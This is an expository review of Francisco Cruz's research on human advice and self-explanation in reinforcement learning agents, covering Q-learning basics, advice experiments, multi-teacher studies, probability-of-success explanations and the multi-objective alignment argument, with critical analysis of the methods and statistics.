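# Francisco Cruz on human advice and explanation as routes to trustworthy, aligned agents

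## Cruz, his collaborators and human-aligned reinforcement learning

Francisco Cruz is a roboticist at UNSW Sydney. He works on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a machine, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. He has studied how people can advise an agent while it learns and how the agent can explain its actions to them. With Richard Dazeley of Deakin University and Peter Vamplew of Federation University, he helped build a research programme called human-aligned reinforcement learning. The term refers to RL in which agents act in line with human interests and social values, and people can understand and guide them.

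Advice and explanation seem to be parts of one idea, in which the agent explains itself, a person spots the mistake, and the person's advice corrects it. No known text by Cruz sets out that argument in full. The case for advice in his papers rests mostly on faster learning and less work for the trainer, while his talk slides deal with explanation, so readers have to combine the two themselves. It remains an open question whether the two methods give people an agent they can understand and correct, where correcting means changing its behaviour lastingly and as intended.

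### A world of twelve squares

An example from Cruz's (2023) talk slides, *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, shows how RL works. An agent has to find its way to a goal on a three-by-four grid. Its *state* is the square it stands on, and its four *actions* are moving down, up, right and left. After each action it gets a new state and a *reward*, a number that is high when things went well and low or negative when they went badly. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*. At the start the policy is no better than guessing, and learning means improving it until the agent collects as much reward as possible over a whole trip.

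Late rewards count for less than early ones. The *discount factor*, written γ and set somewhere between 0 and 1, fixes how much less, and the agent tries to maximise the discounted sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

In an invented example, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and γ is 0.9. The discounted future reward is then 1 from one step away, 0.9 from two steps away and 0.81 from three. Squares nearer the goal have higher values, so the agent can reach it by moving to higher-valued squares, even though only the last step is rewarded.

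The agent has to discover those values for itself. It keeps a *Q-value*, Q(s, a), for each state and action: its estimate of the future reward that follows from taking action a in state s. A common way to learn it, Q-learning, adjusts the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate that sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The bracket measures the agent's surprise, which is what it got plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. With α at 0.5, the first step onto the goal raises the estimate for that move from 0 to 0.5, and the next raises it to 0.75. On later trips, some of that value spreads back to the previous square, then to the one before that. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value but occasionally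 tries another in case it is better. On a real robot, those trial moves take time and sometimes break things, which is much of the reason for giving the agent advice.

Cruz's trained agent had these Q-values in state 0: −0.181 for down, −0.411 for right, and −0.998 for both up and left. All four are negative, so his grid presumably includes penalties as well as rewards, and up and left probably take the agent off the edge. It is easy to see from the values that the agent should go down, but they mean little to anyone who has not just had Q-values explained to them. Cruz called them "pointless" for a non-expert and had the agent give its chance of reaching the goal instead, which was 73.6% for going down. Q-values are also easy to misreport. *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) reused the grid as an "island"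 for a survey and omitted the minus sign from −0.181.

### Who brought what

Cruz came to this work through research on human advice. His doctoral thesis at the University of Hamburg under Stefan Wermter, *Teaching Robots With Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Cruz, 2017), studied interactive RL, in which a person or another agent advises the learner while it learns. *Training Agents With Interactive Reinforcement Learning and Contextual Affordances*, also from his time in Hamburg, applies the method to simulated robots cleaning a table. He later lectured at Deakin, and by 2019 he was publishing with Dazeley and Vamplew on agents that explain themselves. He joined UNSW in 2022, according to UNSW's *Dr Francisco Cruz Naranjo*.

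His grants reflect his turn from advice to explanation. Universidad Central de Chile, his second affiliation on many papers, lists a project of his on interactive feedback for robot control that ran from May 2019 to May 2021. The next, on "human-like explainable robotic systems", ran from June 2021 to June 2023. He still works on advice. A 2026 conference paper in UNSW's list of his publications concerns agents with several teachers, and its title refers to "catastrophic failure" when the teachers show little disagreement. The list now also includes work on drawing robots, language models and human pose estimation.

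Vamplew and Dazeley have a longer history together. Both hold doctorates from the University of Tasmania. Vamplew has worked in Ballarat, at what is now Federation University, since 2005, according to the university's *Professor Peter Vamplew*. Dazeley was his colleague there from 2007 until moving to Deakin in 2018. Both work on multi-objective RL, in which the agent receives a separate reward for each thing that matters, instead of starting from a single total. Deakin University's *Professor Richard Dazeley* also lists Dazeley as lead investigator of the school's research on explainability for human-aligned autonomous systems.

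Some of the advice work also came from Federation, where Adam Bignold completed a doctorate on rule-based interactive RL in 2019. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that lets an agent keep and reuse advice, and credits Bignold and Cruz equally. Judging from careers and author lists, Cruz broadly contributed work on robots and human trainers, while Vamplew and Dazeley contributed work on multiple objectives and a concern with AI safety. The division is less clear in their joint papers.

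### One reward or several

The programme's deepest argument about alignment comes from *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018), by Vamplew, Dazeley, Foale, Firmin and Mummery. Cruz was not a co-author.

Vamplew and colleagues start from the premise that as AI systems grow more capable, people need to constrain what the systems do to keep them beneficial. Ethicists, lawyers and safety researchers have offered different frameworks for such constraints, but all of them require a decision to take account of several factors that may conflict. Vamplew and colleagues show that these frameworks can be expressed as utility functions, which score outcomes by how good they are. They argue that the usual rule for acting on such scores, maximum expected utility, supports conflicting objectives poorly. That rule averages the score over the possible outcomes of each action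 and selects the action with the highest average. They propose instead keeping a vector of utilities, with one entry per objective, and choosing among the vectors by a non-linear rule.

A non-linear rule can select a compromise that no weighted sum would. Suppose a hospital robot can take a fast route that scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a cautious route that scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, or a middle route that scores 4 on both. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the middle route always totals 4, while the better of the other two always totals at least 5. No choice of weights will therefore select the middle route, though it may well be the one the hospital wants. The rule "safety of at least 3, then as much speed as possible" does select it. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, a post on an AI safety forum, describes threshold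 rules of this sort among the ways to combine objectives.

An obvious reply is to build the threshold into a function that turns each vector into one number, then maximise that number. This works for a one-off choice, since a single number can rank three routes in any order. It is harder in RL because the agent adds up its rewards step by step, and a threshold on the total is not a sum of thresholds on the steps. Whether one more bump against a trolley matters depends on how many bumps came before. A designer can add the running count of bumps to the state, but this gives the agent more states to learn about. So a single reward is less limited than the argument can make it sound, but using one may take a good deal of extra design work.

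"Reward is Enough", a 2021 paper by the prominent RL researchers Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, takes the opposite view, that maximising reward can account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. Lecture slides on the paper from McGill University present reward as a flexible way to represent goals, such as minimising hunger for an animal or maximising cleanliness for a kitchen robot. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley criticised the reliance on a single reward number in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work. If the kitchen robot in the slides is rewarded only for cleanliness, it has no reason not to throw out the crockery. A defender of the single reward can add a penalty for lost crockery, but must then again choose how much weight to give it against cleanliness.

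But separate rewards do not help if the designer forgot to include the crockery, because the vector will omit it just as the sum did. The 2018 paper claims only to overcome "many of the issues" with maximum expected utility. Vamplew went further in the online discussion, calling a multi-objective approach "essential" if artificial general intelligence built by RL is to have any chance of serving human interests. The 2018 argument gives good reason to think several objectives help, but it does not show that they are essential.

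Cruz's own experiments barely address this. His grid-world and robot-navigation agents assign a single Q-value to each action. He comes closest to the multi-objective argument as one of five supervisors of Hadassah Harland's doctoral project at Deakin. CSIRO's *AI Apology* describes the project as a way for agents with several objectives to acknowledge misaligned behaviour and repair trust.

### The workshops and the special issue

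In August 2021, Cruz organised a workshop on "human-aligned reinforcement learning" at the International Conference on Development and Learning, with Thommen George Karimpanal of Deakin and Miguel Solis of Universidad Andrés Bello in Chile. In their call for papers, HARL Workshop (2021), they argued that reinforcement learning had become much more efficient, but that most of the work ignored human and other contextual factors that matter for trustworthiness around robots. They wanted research on avoiding unsafe actions during learning, solutions people can interpret and policies that take account of context. Their topics included explanation, learning from human advice and demonstrations, safe exploration, fairness and moral uncertainty.

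The word "aligned" appears in the workshop's title but not in its description. The list of topics omits multi-objective RL, although Vamplew gave an invited talk on it. Three years later, the organisers called for a second meeting, at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation in Yokohama. Their call, HARL Workshop (2024), reprints the text almost word for word, including Cruz's old Deakin address, and does not define the programme more precisely.

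Cruz, Karimpanal and colleagues (2023) come closest to stating their purpose in an editorial, *Human-aligned reinforcement learning for autonomous agents and robots*, which introduced a special issue of the journal *Neural Computing and Applications* that grew out of the first workshop. They call it imperative that agents behave in line with human interests and social values, especially when the agents have bodies or are becoming more independent. They introduce human feedback with the words "in addition to ensuring aligned behaviors" and say its benefit is more efficient and context-aware learning. They write that agents should "ideally" explain their actions in terms people can understand, and perhaps predict the outcomes of actions they did not take.

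In that passage, the editors mention every element of the joint argument but do not make the argument itself. They treat feedback as a goal alongside alignment, and they do not say that explanations help people give better feedback. The editorial will appeal to readers who already believe that advice and explanation produce aligned agents, but it does not support that belief.

The issue's 17 papers are varied, and "human-aligned" seems to have been a broad category. Love, Ajoodha and Rosman have an agent estimate how reliable each of its advisers is, so that a bad one does less damage. Harnack and colleagues looked for a single best rate of human feedback in robot tasks and concluded that there is none, because the best rate depends on the task and the agent's current skill. Celemin and Kober built agents that ask for help when they are unsure. Pierson and colleagues tested explanations on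 users and found that the trust people reported did not directly track performance, which is a problem for anyone who judges whether an agent is trustworthy by asking people if they trust it. Mishra and Arora balance a pole on a cart, a problem that involves no people.

### Who has taken it up

The workshop drew people from outside the founding circle, more so the second time. The 2021 programme on the HARL Workshop website lists 12 invited speakers, and at least five of them, including Vamplew and Dazeley, had already written papers with Cruz. None of the five invited speakers in 2024 appears among his co-authors in UNSW's list of his conference papers. Eight of the ten papers accepted in 2024 had no organiser among their authors, and outside groups won the best-paper award and both runner-up places. One runner-up, Finn Rietz, had also contributed to the special issue with one of Cruz's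 Hamburg co-authors. There is no sign of a third edition as of December 2026.

Workshop papers are weak evidence of Cruz's influence, though, because people submit to meetings whose organisers' methods they never use. Among the 2024 titles, the one that most plainly builds on his earlier work is a paper he co-wrote. Citations are slightly better evidence. As of May 2026, Scopus counted 81 citations for the Hamburg paper on table-cleaning robots, 18 for *An evaluation methodology for interactive reinforcement learning with simulated users* by Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, and 10 for the paper on persistent advice by Bignold and colleagues. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, but judging by these figures, other researchers know Cruz's advice work mainly through what he did before the Australian collaboration began.

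AI safety researchers have shown some interest in the multi-objective argument. Two surveys of the field, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), cite the 2018 paper. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donors' money, gave Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley $126,500 for multi-objective RL in AI safety from 2023 to 2026, and a Berkeley organisation concerned with existential risk gave $12,500 for software. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues offer the approach as a tool for pluralistic alignment, which tries to make AI answer to people whose values differ. Cruz holds neither grant, and there is no comparable record of safety researchers taking up his papers on advice and explanation.

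## How people advise a learning agent and what the agent does with the advice

### Judging an action and recommending one

A person who watches a robot learn can advise it in two ways. With *evaluative advice*, the person judges an action the robot has already taken, as in "that was wrong". With *informative advice*, the person recommends what to do next, as in "turn left now".

Evaluative advice changes the reward the agent receives after it acts. If the environment gives −1 and the person's approval adds 1, the agent updates its Q-value as though the move had earned 0. Informative advice comes before the action and replaces the agent's own choice. It leaves the reward unchanged, so the agent learns the real consequences of a move it might not have tried.

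A recommendation can carry more information than a judgement. A yes-or-no judgement carries at most one bit, while a choice among n actions carries up to log₂ n bits, or about 2.8 bits for the seven actions of Cruz's table-cleaning robot. But recommending an action also demands more of the person, who has to know the right action in advance, whereas judging an action only requires seeing how it turned out.

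### Twenty people and a car in a valley

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial to find out which kind of advice people give better. Ten university students gave evaluative advice and ten gave informative advice. None had experience of machine learning.

The task was Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build momentum. It can accelerate left, accelerate right or coast, and it receives a reward of −1 for every step. The best policy is to keep accelerating in the direction of travel. The researchers explained this solution to all the students beforehand, so the trial tested how well people deliver advice they already have. At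 each step, a student had half a second to press one of two keys or do nothing. The keys meant good or bad in one group and left or right in the other. Each student trained one agent for a single episode and stopped when they decided it had learned or when they got tired.

Recommendations were right 94.87% of the time and judgements 48.47%, according to Bignold and colleagues' later paper on persistent advice. Students who recommended actions also gave advice on 47.3% of steps, compared with 26.9% for those who gave judgements, and on more than twice as many steps in total. Both groups were about equally content with the time they had put in.

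With ten people in each group, the evidence is very strong only for the difference in accuracy (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹). It is reasonably strong for the difference in total steps (p = 0.037). The difference in the rate of advice (p = 0.11) counts as significant only because Bignold and colleagues set their threshold at 0.1146 instead of the usual 0.05. They attribute the higher threshold to the small number of participants, but 0.1146 is also the exact p-value of another of their comparisons.

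The students could recommend only left or right, so both kinds of advice carried at most one bit, and extra information in a recommendation cannot explain the result. In practice, if errors fall evenly on both answers, a yes-or-no judgement that is right 48.47% of the time conveys less than a thousandth of a bit, and a recommendation that is right 94.87% of the time conveys about 0.7 bits.

Bignold and colleagues suspect that students who knew the solution still judged the agent's moves badly because they pressed the keys late. The best action usually stays the same from one step to the next, so a late "left" is probably still correct. But an untrained agent keeps changing its action, so a late "good" often gets applied to a different move. The errors fit this explanation, since wrong recommendations were concentrated in the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes. The students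 also approved 66% of the moves they judged. If the agent moved at random among its three actions, a person who approved 66% of moves without looking would be right about 45% of the time, which is not much worse than the students did.

The half-second limit and the long runs of identical best actions favour recommendations. People would probably judge better if the task were slower or if they could pause the robot first.

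### Keeping the advice

In most interactive RL, the agent uses advice once and discards it, so the trainer has to repeat it whenever the same situation comes up. Bignold and colleagues had the agent store it. With informative advice, each step works like this:

1. If the trainer recommends an action, the agent takes it and stores it along with the current state.
2. If the trainer gives no advice, the agent looks for stored advice on this state. If there is some, it follows it with a probability that starts at 80%.
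3. Otherwise it chooses for itself in the usual way.

The probability that the agent reuses advice falls by 5% each episode. If that means five percentage points, the agent stops reusing advice after 16 episodes. If it means 5% of the current value, the probability is still 29% after 20 episodes.

The decay limits the harm from wrong advice. Bignold and colleagues also tried an agent that always followed its stored advice, with an adviser as accurate as the students. It did well for a few episodes, but wrong recommendations accumulated until the car could no longer build enough momentum to climb. With decay, the agent comes to rely on its own Q-values, and by then the good advice has led it to moves worth repeating.

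Stored praise also has to fade because it can cancel the penalty of 1 that the agent receives for each step in Mountain Car. If the praise adds 1 whenever the agent repeats an approved move, the agent can drive back and forth forever without losing any reward.

The advisers in these experiments were programs, not people. Each gave advice on a fixed share of steps, and a fixed share of that advice was correct. The "realistic" advisers used the rates from the student trial, and the "pessimistic" ones used half those rates. Using programs makes the experiments easy to run and repeat, but their mistakes are random, while the students' mistakes clustered in one part of the valley.

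With a realistic adviser, the agent that stored recommendations learned much faster than the one that discarded them, and it received an average of 255 per experiment instead of 134,590. Some of the drop comes from the experiment's design, because the adviser never advised a storing agent twice on the same state, and the task has only 400 states. This also meant that the adviser could not correct a mistake. With a pessimistic adviser, whose recommendations were wrong more than half the time, storing them made the agent do worse because it kept repeating the errors.

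An agent that stored realistic evaluative advice learned faster than an agent with no advice, even though more than half the judgements were wrong. Bignold and colleagues credit memory together with the decay, which lets the agent eventually disregard bad advice. That would explain why the advice did little harm, but it is not clear how the advice helped.

### One piece of advice for many situations

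A trainer can save more effort by giving the agent a rule, such as "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right". Bignold and colleagues organise such rules with *ripple-down rules*, a method for building a decision tree one exception at a time. The agent shows the trainer the action it intends to take and the situation in which the trainer originally gave the advice behind it. If the trainer disagrees, they say what is different this time, and that difference becomes the condition for a new rule. The trainer does not need to understand the rest of the tree. This method comes closest, of all the advice methods here, to an agent that explains itself so that a person can correct it, though the experiments used a program as the trainer.

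Bignold and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated car with eight collision sensors. The car's reward at each step was its current speed, with a penalty of 100 for a crash. Its adviser used two rules that the researchers wrote: turn left if there is an obstacle on the right, and turn right if there is one on the left. Giving the advice state by state took 232 interactions, while giving it as rules took 2. The two advised agents performed about equally well, and both did better than a car with no adviser. These counts leave out the effort of composing the advice, which the researchers did not measure. They expect a rule to take more time and thought than a single recommendation.

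Exact states rarely recur when a robot has a camera or continuous sensor readings, so advice stored for a single state would hardly ever apply. In *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021) therefore used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group similar states, and stored each recommendation for a whole group. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to cross a room while avoiding obstacles. *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Bignold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the robot learned only slightly sooner than one that discarded its advice.

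The grouping may have been too coarse. Each state was a colour image of 12,288 numbers, and the method sorted all the images into four groups. If the robot kept one action per group, it stored only four recommendations. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) point out that groups this large may contain situations that need different actions. They replaced the groups with an encoder, a neural network that condenses the last 16 states into a short code. They trained it to predict a teacher's actions, so that situations needing the same action should get similar codes. The agent looks for stored advice with a similar code and reuses it only if the closest matches largely agree. Reuse still starts at 80% but fades more slowly. The new method sped up early learning, especially in the harder tasks.

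The encoder, however, needs many examples of a teacher doing the task. Liang and Cruz got these from a trained network, but a person who gives only occasional advice could not supply enough of them.

### Good teachers and bad advice

Cruz studied the quality of advice before he moved to Australia. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) trained 100 agents to clean a table in simulation, then used some of them to teach others. The agent with the highest score was a worse teacher than an all-round agent with a lower score. The top scorer nearly always took the shorter of two routes to a clean table and had never visited some of the states on the other, so it had no useful advice to give there. The all-round agent had explored both routes about equally, and the agents it taught learned faster and earned more reward.

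They also varied how often the advice was right. Advice that was right 80% of the time was little better than none, while advice that was right 95% of the time was nearly as good as perfect advice. Giving advice more often made much less difference than making it more accurate. Mistakes did a lot of harm in this task because a wrong move often ended the attempt. The advice from students in the Mountain Car trial would have been just about accurate enough, if people can advise as well on table-cleaning. An agent that followed only a quarter of the advice coped better when the advice was poor, but gained less when it was good.

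With several teachers, the agent also has to decide which one to follow. Mesto and Cruz (2025) studied this in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, using a ten-by-ten grid and teachers that were trained agents, not people. In one experiment, the goal moved every ten episodes among five positions, each with its own specialist teacher, and the program always consulted the teacher for the current goal. The agent reached the goal 18.1% of the time without teachers and 85% of the time with teachers that were always available and always right.

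Mesto and Cruz report that learning failed when either the availability or the accuracy of teachers fell below 0.6, but their results look more like a gradual decline, in which one can partly make up for the other. The average reward was still 2.9 when teachers were available 40% of the time but always right, and 3.4 when they were always available but right 40% of the time, compared with −15.83 without teachers. Wrong advice in this experiment also meant the worst possible action, whereas a person's mistakes would usually be milder.

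### The "conservative" teacher

In another experiment, Mesto and Cruz kept the goal fixed and trained five teachers with different rewards. The student always consulted the teacher with the highest running total of reward. It chose the teacher they call conservative 93.16% of the time, which they interpret as a preference for safety and consistency over high rewards.

| Teacher | Goal reward | Reward per step | Share of choices |
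|---|---|---|---|
| High reward | 100 | −0.1 | 0.7% |
| Low penalty | 10 | −0.01 | 4.7% |
| Balanced | 10 | −0.1 | 1.4% |
| High penalty | 10 | −1 | 0.0% |
| Conservative | 5 | −0.05 | 93.2% |

The conservative teacher's rewards are exactly half the balanced teacher's. Halving every reward halves every Q-value but keeps their order, so the best action in each square stays the same. The conservative teacher's rewards also vary half as much, but only because they are on a smaller scale.

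Mesto and Cruz also list a penalty of −10 for an episode that exceeds 100 steps, but they do not give a separate value for each teacher. If the penalty stayed at −10 for the conservative teacher, that teacher's rewards were not all exactly halved. The best policy never incurs the penalty, though, because no square is more than 18 moves from the goal.

In fact, all five teachers should learn much the same thing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal reward G and a cost c for each earlier step, reaching the goal in d moves is worth

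0.9ᵈ⁻¹ (G + 10c) − 10c

This falls as d grows for every teacher in the table, so a shortest route is always best. Any real differences in their advice must come from imperfect training. Mesto and Cruz gave the teachers different starting squares and exploration rates, and if they list the rates in the same order as the teachers, the conservative teacher explored most. It may simply have been the best all-rounder, like the good teacher in the table-cleaning study.

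Mesto and Cruz's explanation is that the student fails a lot early on, so teachers with small step penalties build up better totals. But the student rarely chose the low-penalty teacher, whose step penalty was five times smaller than the conservative teacher's and whose goal reward was twice as large. The time penalty could account for this. If the conservative teacher's time penalty was also halved, to −5, it would have lost about 10 points in a failed episode, while the low-penalty teacher lost about 11. Its lead would then have come from how the program kept score. The conservative teacher led in 24 of the 25 settings, so something consistently favoured it, but there is no good reason to think it was caution.

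### When the teachers agree

Several teachers can also advise a student by voting. Mesto and Cruz (2026) tested this in *The Consensus Paradox*, using four trained agents as teachers on a grid where the goal kept changing. A vote weighted by each teacher's confidence produced the most agreement but the worst results. The student succeeded 32.3% of the time, compared with 34.5% when it picked a teacher at random. Mesto and Cruz explain that the vote amplified outdated expertise. A teacher can have a clear favourite action because it learned the old goal thoroughly, but the goal may have moved since then.

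They conclude that disagreement is a useful signal when the environment changes, but the evidence is modest. The gap is 2.2 percentage points, both methods failed about two-thirds of the time, and the correlation between disagreement and performance was 0.277, which accounts for less than 8% of the variation. It probably matters more to know which teacher's goal is current, as the program did in the 2025 experiment with moving goals. Still, agreement among advisers is poor evidence that their advice is up to date.

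### What the advice is for

In the student trial, Bignold and colleagues wanted agents to learn faster with less work for the trainer, and in 2022 Cruz and colleagues gave the same reasons for broad-persistent advice. In 2026, Liang and Cruz still measured success by reward during training and by how often the agent reused its advice. Mesto and Cruz come closer to addressing alignment when they suggest that a conservative bias could help keep robots safe, but this suggestion depends on the doubtful reading of their results.

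An agent that learns quickly from advice may not keep the behaviour once the advice stops. Liang and Cruz trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk without two of its speed readings. A network that had learned with all of the readings gave it advice. The robot averaged about 2,500 points per episode with advice and about 1,400 without it. The adviser could presumably use the speeds that the robot lacked, so the robot could not have learned to reproduce all of the advice by itself.

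The agent is designed to follow persistent advice less over time, which is a problem if the advice is right and the reward is wrong. The simulated car earned reward for speed, while its adviser cared only about avoiding obstacles. Bignold and colleagues count the advice as incorrect where driving close to an obstacle would let the car go faster, and they expect the agent to learn to ignore it. That is fine if people want speed, but if someone told the car to keep its distance because children play there, the car would gradually stop following the instruction.

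## How an agent explains its actions by their chance of success

If someone asks a reinforcement learning agent why it took an action, the literal answer is that the action had the highest Q-value. In his talk slides, Cruz calls such answers "not acceptable", whether the agent says the action maximises future reward or comes next under the optimal policy. His agent in the twelve-square grid instead gives the action's chance of reaching the goal, and it uses the same measure to answer "why not?" questions. Going down had a 73.6% chance, going right 65.6% and going left none.

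In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) call this number the probability of success and give three ways to compute it. They wanted explanations that refer to the robot's goal, because most earlier work explained an action by a feature of what the robot perceived.

### Counting, learning and introspection

The *memory-based* method counts. The agent lists every move it makes on a trip, and if the trip ends at the goal, it credits each move on the list with a success. The probability of success for an action in a given state is then

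P = Tₛ / Tₜ

where Tₜ is the number of times the agent has taken that action there, and Tₛ is how many of those times the trip went on to succeed.

Cruz and colleagues' algorithm empties the list at the start of each episode, so it appears to need memory only for two tables of counts and the current list. Their own estimate is the number of states times the number of actions, times the average length of an episode, times the number of episodes, which would rule out the method for most real robots. A bigger obstacle than memory is that counting, like advice stored for single states, only works if the same states recur.

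The *learning-based* method keeps a second table next to the Q-values and updates it after every step:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [ φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next, and φ is a success flag, which is 1 if the move completes the task and 0 otherwise. The rule is much like the one for Q-values, except that the flag replaces the reward and there is no discount, so a success ten moves away counts as much as one on the next move. The extra table doubles the memory the agent needs. An agent that works from images needs a second neural network instead.

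The *introspection-based* method stores nothing extra and works from the Q-value alone. If the only reward is R, at the end, and the agent discounts it n times, then Q is roughly Rγⁿ. The agent can therefore work out from Q how far away the reward is. Cruz and colleagues turn that distance into a percentage with the formula

P = 1 + ½ log₁₀(Q / R)

and replace any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. For a Q-value of 0.621 and a final reward of 1, the logarithm is −0.207, half of that is −0.103, and P is 89.7%. If moves sometimes go astray, they also multiply P by 1 − σ, where σ is the chance of that happening. Someone has to tell the agent what σ is.

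### How closely the three agree

Cruz and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk through several rooms to reach a table. There were two equally long routes, and each of the four rooms along the way had an exit that ended the attempt. The robot received a reward of 1 for reaching the table and −1 for leaving by an exit. They trained 20 agents for 300 episodes each and judged the other methods against the counting method, because it uses what actually happened to the robot.

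During training, the introspection method's estimates for moves from the first room typically differed from the counting method's by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the learning method's by about 10 to 13. For comparison, a copy of the counting results with random noise added differed by 13 to 16 points. In a version of the task where moves went astray 10% of the time, the learning method did slightly worse than the noisy copy for one action.

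Cruz and colleagues conclude that both newer methods can replace counting, and also point to high correlations between the three. But any three measures that start near zero and rise as the robot learns will correlate. Cruz and colleagues also chose the shape of the introspection formula to fit the other two methods, so some of the agreement results from that choice.

An appendix gives results from a room further along, where moves again go astray 10% of the time. From there, going right leads towards the table and going left leads out of the building.

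| Method | Extra memory, according to Cruz and colleagues | Chance after going right | Chance after going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Grows with every episode | 86.91% | 4.76% |
| Learning | One more table | 93.75% | 14.60% |
| Introspection | None | 85.93% | 22.67% |

The robot that tries to go left leaves the building nine times out of ten, so its true chance of success is at most 10%. Only the counting method gives an estimate within that limit. The average Q-value for going left was 0.1202, which is also too high, since a move that earns a reward of −1 nine times out of ten cannot have a value above about −0.8. Presumably the agents rarely tried the exit and never learned its value accurately. This is a general problem with answering "why not?", because the question is usually about an action the agent has seldom taken.

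### Is it a probability?

The learning method gives the estimate closest to a real probability. Once the agent's behaviour has settled, its table estimates how often the agent will succeed if it keeps behaving the same way, including its occasional exploratory moves.

The counting method measures how often the agent succeeded in the past, when it was less skilled. Suppose an agent fails on its first 50 trips through a room and succeeds on the next 50. The count gives 50%, although the agent may now succeed every time. In the experiment, after 50 episodes, the robot's estimated chance of success from the first room was 70.46% if it went right and 48.09% if it went left, even though the two routes were equally good. In the version where moves could go astray, the estimates were 51.02% for right and 68.99% for left. Cruz and colleagues attribute the reversal to which route the robot happened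 to explore first. A person who heard these figures would probably think they described the building. Cruz and colleagues warn that an early explanation can sound coherent but be wrong, and so create unjustified trust.

The introspection method's estimate of success measures distance to the goal. With the discount factor γ at 0.9 and a single reward at the end, each additional step lowers the estimate by about 2.3 percentage points. A route that is certain to succeed scores 54% if 20 steps remain after the next one, and 0% if 44 remain. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the 20-step route's score to 96% without making the robot any more likely to arrive.

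The formula can also rate a risky action as more likely to succeed than a safe one. Suppose one action reaches the goal immediately half the time and otherwise ends the trip with no reward, while another is certain to reach the goal but leaves ten more steps to go. Their Q-values are 0.5 and 0.349, so the agent chooses the risky action. Using introspection, it would explain that this action has an 85% chance of success and the safe one 77%. The true figures are 50% and 100%. If failure gave a reward of −1, as it did in the robot's building, the risky action would have a Q-value of 0 and the formula would give it a 0% chance. The logarithm is undefined for negative Q-values, so the 73.6% in Cruz's grid, where the best move had a Q-value of −0.181, could not have come from this method.

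Introspection does have one advantage, which is that its explanations fit the agent's choices. A higher Q-value never gives a lower percentage, so when the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, no other action has a higher percentage. With the learned table, the gambling agent's explanation would show that it took a 50% chance over a certainty. That would be awkward but much more useful to the person asking, because it would show that the agent's choices depend on speed as well as success. It would also show that the 50% chance was never the reason for the choice, since the agent chooses by its Q-values and Cruz and colleagues keep the second table only for explanation.

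They did not check the percentages against how often a trained robot went on to succeed from each room. That would be the natural test, because about 70% of the moves a robot gives a 70% chance should end in success.

### Beyond the grid and the rooms

Introspection is the easiest method to apply to harder tasks, and Cruz's group has relied on it heavily. In the 2020 paper, they used it for a robot arm that had to sort six objects using camera images. After training, the method estimated a 59% chance of success for grabbing an object and 38% for moving left. These figures are hard to interpret because the estimate can be well below 100% even for an arm that never fails. The arm earned 0.4 for each of the first five objects and 1 for the last, for a total of 3. If it sorted an object every three steps without a mistake, the discounted value at the start would be about 1.12, which the formula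 converts to a 79% chance of success.

In a car-racing game, Portugal, Cruz and colleagues found that the learning method gave higher probabilities of success than introspection but used slightly more computing power (*Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment*, 2022). One would expect higher probabilities from the learning method in a long task, because it does not discount distant successes.

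*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* (Ayala, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) extends introspection to a task with no natural end. Such a task has no final reward to compare with, and Cruz's slides mention the "maximal reward per step" instead. A percentage computed that way presumably describes how well the agent is doing compared with the best it could do, so "probability of success" is a misleading name for it.

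Success is much clearer in a game. Opazo, Ayala and colleagues (2024), in *EXplainable Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Competitive Scenario*, had agents estimate their chance of winning for each available action. The agents won several rounds during training, but the estimates showed that they could not keep up a steady level of play. This suggests that developers could also use the estimates to follow an agent's training.

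### What people thought of the explanations

In their 2022 survey, Cruz and colleagues tested whether people without technical training prefer percentages to Q-values. They recruited 228 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and excluded the roughly one-fifth who finished in under five minutes. The remaining 183 saw images or videos of a robot before and after an action, in four settings: the grid, the simulated rooms, the sorting arm and a real Nao robot, a small humanoid. For each action, the survey randomly showed either a Q-value or a probability of success. Each person rated eight explanations from 0 (not at all useful) to 10 (extremely useful).

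Cruz and colleagues compared 84 people who rated their knowledge of machine learning at 0 to 2 out of 10 with 22 who rated it at 8 to 10. On average, the first group rated explanations that used Q-values at 1.94 and explanations that used probabilities at 7.56. The self-described experts rated the Q-value explanations at 7.33 and the probability explanations at 8.36.

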